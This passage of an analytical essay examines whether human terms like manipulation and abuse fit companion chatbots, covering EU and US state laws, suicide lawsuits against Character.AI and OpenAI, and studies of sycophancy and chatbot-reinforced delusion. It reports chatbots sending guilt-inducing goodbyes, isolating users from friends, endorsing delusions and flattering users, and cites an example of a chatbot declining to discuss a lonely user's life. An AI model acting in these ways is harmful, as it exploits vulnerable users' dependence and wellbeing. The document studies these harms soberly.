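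EU consumer law is easier to use in one respect, because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that distort, or are likely to distort, consumers' "transactional" decisions, such as whether to buy or cancel something. Krook cites the legal scholar Claire Boine, whose Replika chatbot discouraged her from deleting the app and told her, "I won't allow you to leave me". The directive might cover such a message, since official guidance suggests that a decision to spend more time on a website can count as transactional. But a user's decision not to ring her sister is not transactional, even if a chatbot influenced it. The directive also gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but a lonely adult may not qualify.

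The rules on medical devices have a different gap, since they depend on what the manufacturer intends its software to do. Software for treating depression can be a medical device, but software for "lifestyle and well-being purposes" is not. Replika's terms of service describe it as designed to improve users' mood and state that the company is not a provider of healthcare or medical devices. A company can therefore stay outside these rules by how it describes its product, even if many customers use it as a therapist.

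Krook also discusses two proposals on compensation. The Commission has since withdrawn the one that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. The other became the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone meant to cause the damage.

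### American laws that list the conduct

Several American states have taken a more concrete approach. Washington's House Bill 2225, which the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that lead a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), a version that the Senate later amended, lists eight techniques:

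- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
- mimicking a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
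- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going

A clinician would recognise most of this list. The user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply are enough to establish fake distress. Isolation is harder to establish because the consumer protection statute uses the word "designed", which raises the philosophers' disagreement again. If Ruth were fifteen, the message about her friends would tend to isolate her, but the company could argue that nobody designed it to. Her lawyers might reply that an output can count as designed if training selected for replies that keep people talking.

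An earlier text, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, would have required operators to prohibit three manipulative techniques outright. The House lengthened the list but weakened the duty to taking "reasonable measures". Under that standard, one bad message would not necessarily put a company in breach if it had tested its model carefully, but the message would be hard to defend if the company had done no testing.

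The House text defines a companion chatbot by its ability to give humanlike responses and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, not by how the company advertises it, so a general assistant with memory could count. It exempts most customer service bots, limited video game characters and some voice assistants. The restrictions on manipulation apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Adults get a reminder every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and the required protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts covers all users (Mayer Brown, 2026).

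Washington's law on AI companion chatbots treats violations as unfair or deceptive acts under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general enforces. Individuals can also sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, but the Consumer Protection Act lets them do so only for injury to their "business or property". Parents who had paid for a subscription might be able to recover the money, but they would need a different kind of lawsuit to claim for their child's distress.

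Oregon passed a comparable law, SB 1546, in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that the law also covers operators who have reason to believe a user is a minor, so a company gains less by not asking users their age. If a minor wants to end a conversation, the chatbot may not produce a message that "simulates emotional distress". This is almost purely a conduct standard, since it applies whether the message came from a persona, a novel or training on user feedback.

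California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure and crisis procedures and, unlike Washington's law, does not list manipulative techniques. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is not one. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

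New York also requires reminders and a crisis protocol. *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says such bills in many ways try to "regulate loneliness". That could raise a constitutional problem, because praise and declarations of love are normally lawful when they come from a person, and companies may argue that the First Amendment also protects them in a chatbot's replies.

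### What the law required of Michelle Carter

The closest human parallel to the suicide cases is *Commonwealth v. Carter*. In July 2014, eighteen-year-old Conrad Roy died by suicide in Massachusetts after his seventeen-year-old girlfriend, Michelle Carter, encouraged him to do it in many text messages. Massachusetts had no law against assisting suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter.

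Involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct that causes a death. The conduct must be intentional and carry a high likelihood of substantial harm to someone else. The court can consider what the defendant knew or what a reasonable person in her position would have realised. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Carter meant to say what she said, but not that she wanted Conrad Roy to die, because her motive was not part of the offence.

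Roy stopped partway through his suicide attempt and told Carter by telephone that he was afraid, and she told him to continue. The judge convicted her in 2017 for that instruction and for failing to call for help afterwards, although she knew the danger he was in. He did not find that her text messages had caused Roy's death. Massachusetts' highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her free speech defence because her words were integral to the crime.

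The Carter case is therefore a weak precedent for treating any encouraging message as manslaughter. Messages sent weeks before the death would not have been enough to convict her. The complaint about Zane Shamblin is closer to Carter's case in timing, because it alleges that ChatGPT kept talking with him in the hours before he died.

It is also hard to find anyone in Carter's position when the messages come from a chatbot. The model is not a legal person, and in most conversations no employee is reading along. Prosecutors would have to treat the company's decision to release the model, or to keep it available, as the reckless act. Carter knew that one particular man was in danger, while a company with hundreds of millions of users may know that some of them almost certainly are without knowing which.

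Companies sometimes have more specific information. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company's computers held information that would have alarmed any human reader. Courts would have to decide whether that means the company knew, or only that it could have found out.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Families have mostly relied on civil claims, which don't require a prosecutor. The first major ruling came in the case of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

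Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output and the public's right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, which left open whether the First Amendment protects it.

She also allowed the product liability claims, so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in it. The lack of a reliable age check, if it is a defect, is clearly a defect in the app. A message such as "only I understand you" is harder to classify. It is an expression, but if training on user feedback made such messages common, a lawyer could argue that the training was a design choice and the message its result. The origin of a message may therefore matter as much in court as it does to philosophers.

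The court dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. This type of claim comes from cases about people who behave outrageously and either intend to cause severe distress or are reckless about causing it. Her claims of defective design and negligence fitted the facts better.

In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's order therefore remains an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

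### The claims against OpenAI

The seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 allege assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, as if ChatGPT or the company were a human offender. They also allege product liability, negligence and breaches of consumer law.

The first group has stronger language and is harder to prove. In California, anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" another person to commit suicide is guilty of a felony. Private plaintiffs can't prosecute a crime, but they can argue in a civil case that a company acted unlawfully by breaking a criminal statute. They would still have to show that someone acted deliberately. The model's words may look deliberate, but the company's employees did not write them. The employees' decisions were about training, testing and release.

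Product liability does not require a guilty mind. In California, a product's design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Weighing risks against benefits usually involves asking whether a safer design was feasible. If Ruth had been seriously injured, her lawyers could ask whether the company trained ChatGPT on signals that reward clinginess and whether another method would have avoided that behavior. Anthropic's success in reducing sycophancy, and the companion app that never pressured users to stay, would be useful evidence that safer designs exist.

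Negligence depends on how careful the company was, including whether it tested long conversations with distressed people and what it did with the results. A company can lose a negligence case even if everyone involved meant well. If its chatbot wrote something appalling, it can still win if it took reasonable precautions or the message did not cause the harm.

Intent can still affect how much a company pays. In California, a jury can award punitive damages if it finds malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding people's safety. The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had intentionally weakened its safeguards on suicide before Adam died. This allegation is about what people at the company decided, so emails and meeting notes would be better evidence than anything ChatGPT wrote.

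In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI mainly disputed causation, pointing to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the referrals to help, and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Its terms prohibited use for self-harm and use by anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT as a tool with instructions, like a ladder with a weight limit. The obvious reply is that a company must also plan for foreseeable misuse, and a distressed teenager ignoring the terms of service is foreseeable.

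AI companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. It suits a forum better than a chatbot, which generates its own replies. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

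### Where intent remains

| Rule | Main approach | Where a state of mind still matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans conduct, with some regard to the company's precautions | "Purposefully", if the Court of Justice reads it literally |
| EU consumer law | Bans conduct towards consumers | Not needed for the distortion itself |
| EU medical device rules | Regulate a product | The manufacturer's stated purpose decides whether they apply |
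| Washington HB 2225 | Lists conduct and requires reasonable measures against it | Knowledge that the user is a minor, and the word "designed" |
| Oregon SB 1546, on goodbyes | Bans conduct | Knowledge of, or reason to believe in, the user's age |
| California SB 243 | Regulates a product through notices and protocols | Knowledge of age, for the extra duties to minors |
| Product liability | Regulates a product | Only for punitive damages |
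| Negligence | Judges the company's care | What the company knew or should have known |
| Assisted suicide and manslaughter claims | Require a person's state of mind, which a court would have to find in the company or impute to it | Deliberate encouragement for the first, recklessness for the second |

Imputing a state of mind is the least common approach. Krook finds it in the AI Act. He thinks the Act's reference to foreseeability makes the argument circular, because a developer counts as intending whatever it could have foreseen. The Commission's guidelines avoid this circularity by treating intent as unnecessary.

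If Ruth were an adult and lost two friends because of one message, none of these rules would help her much. The harm is probably too small for the AI Act, Washington's list protects only minors, and American courts rarely award damages for a broken friendship. Her best chance might be European consumer law, if she could show that the message was likely to keep her using or paying for the app.

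## Whether the comparison misleads

A judge can hold a company liable for its chatbot's messages without deciding how closely the chatbot resembles a person. Calling the chatbot manipulative or abusive makes that question harder to avoid. Even if manipulation doesn't require intent, comparing a chatbot to a person could lead people to blame the wrong party, overlook what the user contributed, exaggerate what happened to the user, or apply a standard that doesn't suit a machine.

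### Blaming the chatbot instead of the company

The word "abuser" implies a person. When readers see a headline that a chatbot turned a boy against his family, they picture a villain and overlook the people who trained, tested and released the product. A company might prefer this, because it can blame the model and retire it without changing the decisions that produced the behaviour.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues explain why the company behind a chatbot is easy to overlook. Someone who talks to a commercial chatbot also has a relationship with its provider, which decides how the chatbot reacts, what it costs and whether it stays available. They compare this to a family with a nanny, where the nanny looks after the child and the parents set the terms. Caring parents who had to let the nanny go would prepare the child for it, because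 the child's welfare matters to them for its own sake. A chatbot's provider, however, has no such built-in concern for the user, and it usually benefits when the user keeps coming back. A chatbot that seems to care about Ruth can make this commercial relationship harder for her to see.

The best reply is that we often criticise things without blaming them, as when a court finds a book libellous or an advertisement misleading. In the same way, we can call a chatbot's message manipulative and hold the company responsible for it.

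A little evidence suggests that people still blame a chatbot's maker when they describe the chatbot in harsh terms. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people thought the company was more liable when its app's reply was needy or forceful. Some Replika users were angry with Luka, the app's maker, because they saw their companions as victims. However, neither study compared descriptions that personify a chatbot with descriptions that don't, so personifying a chatbot may still shift some blame away from its maker.

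The objection is stronger against calling a chatbot an "abuser" than against calling it "manipulative". The word "abuser" also has a practical drawback, because telling Ruth that her chatbot is an abusive boyfriend concedes that it is a boyfriend. She may then try to reform it, as people often do with difficult boyfriends. Her therapist might do better to say, "This app keeps sending you messages that make you feel guilty about seeing your friends."

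Dohnány and colleagues similarly use "beliefs" and "delusions" as shorthand for a chatbot's capacity to play a character who has beliefs, and make no strong claim about what is going on inside the chatbot.

### What the user contributes

A flatmate writes his own texts, but a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has typed, and she may have pressed for the answer she got. Suppose Ruth asks eleven times whether her sister is jealous of her, and the chatbot finally says yes. If a friend had given in like this, we would say Ruth had worn him down. Her persistence is a good reason to call the reply sycophantic rather than manipulative. It doesn't make the reply good, because people in distress often ask for reassurance repeatedly, and anyone who advises them has to expect it.

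Role play is a harder case for the human comparison. Suppose Ruth asks a companion app for a jealous boyfriend called Leo, and Leo sulks when she mentions dinner with friends. She may enjoy this for the same reasons people enjoy jealous heroes in novels. Judging Leo as we would a real boyfriend gives the wrong answer, because he is closer to an actor Ruth has hired to improvise a scene with her.

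The comparison with an actor also shows where Ruth's consent ends. A decent actor stops when his partner steps out of the scene. If Ruth writes that she is really crying and wants to stop, her request no longer covers another jealous line. She also didn't agree to have Leo's notifications interrupt the dinner itself. Someone who picks a character from a menu has agreed to less than someone who wrote the character, because she knows less about what it will say. And a request means little if it comes from a child, or from someone who no longer knows that the story is fiction.

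In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) further analysed the logs of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study. Some of the conversations appeared to begin as role play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere delusion. In such a case, there may be no moment at which the user withdraws her consent, and what she asked for in the first message is a poor guide to what she wants from the four-hundredth.

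Dohnány and colleagues treat the user's contribution as central. Psychiatrists call a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other a *folie à deux*, and Dohnány and colleagues think something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot. They tested this by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user, whose level of paranoia varied, and another play a chatbot, whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Over 300 simulations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because no people took part, this is better evidence of how a model adapts to paranoia than of how a frightened person would respond.

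Mehta and colleagues looked for the same loop in real conversations. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of a later one, and how quickly this effect faded.

| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until half is gone | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
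| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but most of it was gone one turn later. The chatbot's effect on users started much weaker but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger effect. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. The researchers' model fitted the logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

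These results count against the defence that a chatbot only reflects its user, but they don't prove that chatbots caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues showed that one kind of message tended to precede another, but a worsening illness might produce the same sequence. The logs also come from people with relatively severe episodes, and human raters agreed only moderately on which messages were delusional. A proper experiment would involve trying to make people delusional, which would be unethical.

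Shared authorship makes "abuser and victim" a poor description of many of these conversations and affects who deserves blame, but it has less effect on what a chatbot ought to say next. A friend who plays along with a joke about secret messages in the newspaper should stop once he realises that the other person means it, whoever started the joke. Mehta and colleagues recommend a similar test of whether a chatbot can recover after writing something harmful.

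### Words that diagnose the user

Some terms for human behaviour describe the recipient as well as the speaker. Love-bombing, as defined earlier, makes the recipient dependent, so anyone who accuses a chatbot of it is also claiming that the user has become dependent. "Codependency" and "hooked" also describe the user's state of mind. Researchers have not agreed on whether these states exist in chatbot users or how to recognise them.

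In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues review research on problematic AI use and find no common framework. Some researchers apply the American diagnostic manual's criteria for behavioural addictions, while others adapt questionnaires about gaming or social media. Dagnino and colleagues also note that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound idea, given how little evidence there is that heavy users suffer or function worse because of it.

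Other researchers think the idea of addiction is useful. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their viewpoint article offers a framework but doesn't test it. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or worried that they might be. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or found that their work or studies suffered. The posts are good evidence that some people have these problems, but not of how many do, because the researchers looked only at people who already suspected an addiction.

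The evidence for attachment is better. According to Harvard's D3 institute, De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment. In one study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member. Users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

Attachment to a chatbot need not be harmful, and it is easy to mistake for addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief and anger of Replika users who lost erotic role play as similar to withdrawal. But people also grieve and get angry when a dog dies, so these reactions alone don't show addiction. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, suggests looking instead for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular AI changes or disappears, and whose lives suffer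 as a result. The editorial presents this as a proposal rather than an established syndrome, and accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life.

We can still judge the messages despite this uncertainty. "Please don't leave, I need you" is a bad way to answer a goodbye, even if the user logs off unaffected. Words such as "guilt-inducing" should describe the message, and "dependent" should be kept for users who have been shown to be dependent.

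Maurich Novelli and colleagues go further and argue against thinking of chatbots as companions. They warn that applying psychological concepts to chatbots can create false expectations of understanding and care. They see chatbots as tools with clear limits that could help people keep a journal, learn about a condition or monitor their symptoms. They cite a randomised trial in which a specially trained chatbot reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders.

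Seeing chatbots as tools is a reasonable view of what they are for. It is less helpful for judging what they say, because tools don't usually plead with us. We usually judge a tool by whether it works and whether it's safe, and neither standard explains what is objectionable about a chatbot making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. To explain that, we need to know what guilt is and how people use it on each other.

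Treating a chatbot as a tool can also hurt someone who doesn't experience it as one. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who met a safety restriction after showing strong emotion. The user said it felt "like you lost your last chance to talk to people."

### Harms that no person could do

Human standards may also be too lenient. If a woman rings a friend about a quarrel every night, he will eventually say that he is tired or can't go over it again. His limits send her to bed or to somebody else, even if he isn't acting out of virtue. A chatbot will discuss the quarrel at four in the morning for the thirtieth night running. This breaks no human rule, because friends get tired and we have never needed a rule to limit such conversations.

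Maurich Novelli and colleagues suggest that this constant availability encourages people to rely on chatbots for too long. People normally calm each other down, and someone used to a companion that is always there and never threatening might find human company harder work. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Smith and colleagues argue that because chatbots make only superficial requests, their users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. If they are right, a chatbot could harm a person by being undemanding, which we usually consider a good quality in a friend.

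Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people often rated replies written by AI as more empathetic than those written by humans, but still generally preferred a human when they could choose where their empathy came from. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that people don't choose a source of empathy only by how warm its words are, though the preference might not last through years of use.

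The number of users matters as well. Suppose that a possessive message leads one reader in 200,000 to do something dangerous. A man who sends it to three girlfriends in his life will almost certainly never see this happen, but a company whose chatbot sends it to ten million people should expect it about fifty times. Unlike an individual, the company can also test ten versions of a goodbye on a hundred thousand users each and choose the one that keeps users in the conversation longest.

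A defender of the human comparison can answer that chatbots should be compared with people who address a large audience, from whom we already expect more than from private individuals. A radio presenter who tells a tasteless joke about suicide to two million listeners may lose her job, whereas a man who tells it in a pub may only embarrass his friends. We judge the presenter partly by how the joke might affect her most vulnerable listeners.

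The comparison with a presenter accounts for a chatbot's scale, but not for its availability or patience, because no presenter talks to each listener all night. Someone who checks a chatbot's messages one at a time against what a decent person would say will catch pleading and insults. But they will miss effects that build up over many nights of conversation, such as the one Kirk and colleagues found, in which ordinary warmth made people more attached over a month.

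### Which person to compare it with

Comparing a chatbot to "a person" is too vague, because the right standard depends on the chatbot's role. Earp and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely, depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, says it can't discuss their personal life, and recommends looking for help elsewhere. That reply would be inappropriate from a wellness app that screens people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor.

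Their explanation is that people expect different kinds of cooperation in different relationships. They distinguish four:

- **Care:** helping someone because they need it, without expecting a particular return.
- **Transaction:** exchanging benefits and keeping track of what each side owes.
- **Hierarchy:** leading and following, where one person has legitimate authority over the other.
- **Mating:** finding and keeping a sexual partner.

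Each relationship calls for some kinds of behaviour and discourages others. Friends should care for each other and usually should not keep track of who owes what. A boss has authority over an employee and pays her but should not flirt with her, so a sexual remark that would be welcome from her husband is objectionable from her boss. In an American sample, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than how close the two parties were or whether they were related.

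Suppose Ruth has drafted an angry message demanding that her friends apologise. She shows it to someone, who says, "It's perfect. You're always the fair one." The table applies Earp and colleagues' scheme to this reply to show how much the speaker's role matters.

| Who says it | What people expect of the role | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Care, without keeping accounts | Kind, though a better friend might suggest sleeping on it |
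| Romantic partner | Care and mating, between equals | Loyal, but worrying if he praises every step away from her friends |
| Therapist | Care with some authority, for a fee, and no romance | A failure to do her job, even if she says it only once |
| Salesperson | Transaction | Ordinary flattery, provided Ruth knows he is selling something |
| Religious leader | Care with authority | An abuse of his position if he is teaching her to depend on his approval |

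The last row uses "religious leader" because "cult leader" already implies that someone has abused a position of trust. Comparing a chatbot to a cult leader therefore assumes what the comparison is meant to test. "Abusive partner" has the same problem. A useful comparison starts with a role whose duties we can state before we read the message.

Earp and colleagues say their model describes what people expect, not whether those expectations are right. Expectations also vary between cultures. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after each other without counting favours, while those in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. A chatbot used in both places will have users with different ideas of how a friend behaves.

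Advertising is a fair place to start when deciding which role a given chatbot has. Smith and colleagues quote Replika's website, which calls the product "the AI companion who cares" and promises that it is "Always on your side." A company that says this can't fairly complain when people judge its product as they would judge a friend. A good friend wouldn't make the second promise, though, because good friends sometimes tell you that you are in the wrong.

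Advertising is less helpful for identifying the role of a general assistant, which may fix a spreadsheet and later discuss a quarrel, so its role has to be judged from the conversation. Once Ruth asks whether to send her message, the assistant is acting as an adviser, and we can expect it to do what a sensible adviser would, including taking some account of her friends' side of the story.

None of these roles includes the company. The closest human equivalent may be a friend who earns a commission for every hour Ruth spends with him. She might greatly enjoy that time, but she would want to know about the commission, and knowing would make her warier when he asked her to stay.

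Earp and colleagues point out that frequently reminding users of the commercial arrangement behind a companion chatbot may leave them feeling that it doesn't really care about them. Without reminders, users may believe that it does and confide more than they otherwise would. The second risk seems worse, because users who are disappointed by the reminders have at least learned something true.

Developers have begun to write their own standards, some of which rely on the human comparison. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. In its Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, OpenAI relies more on describing conduct. It tells models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering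 users, for instance through psychological manipulation, and to respect users' ties to other people instead of encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

The original message to Ruth, about friends who see only part of her, would fail both standards unless she had asked for it in a role play. The companies wrote these rules and can change them, and having a rule doesn't prove that a model follows it. But a developer that has told its model not to isolate people has accepted that a chatbot's words can be of a wrongful kind, whatever it thinks about the chatbot's mind.
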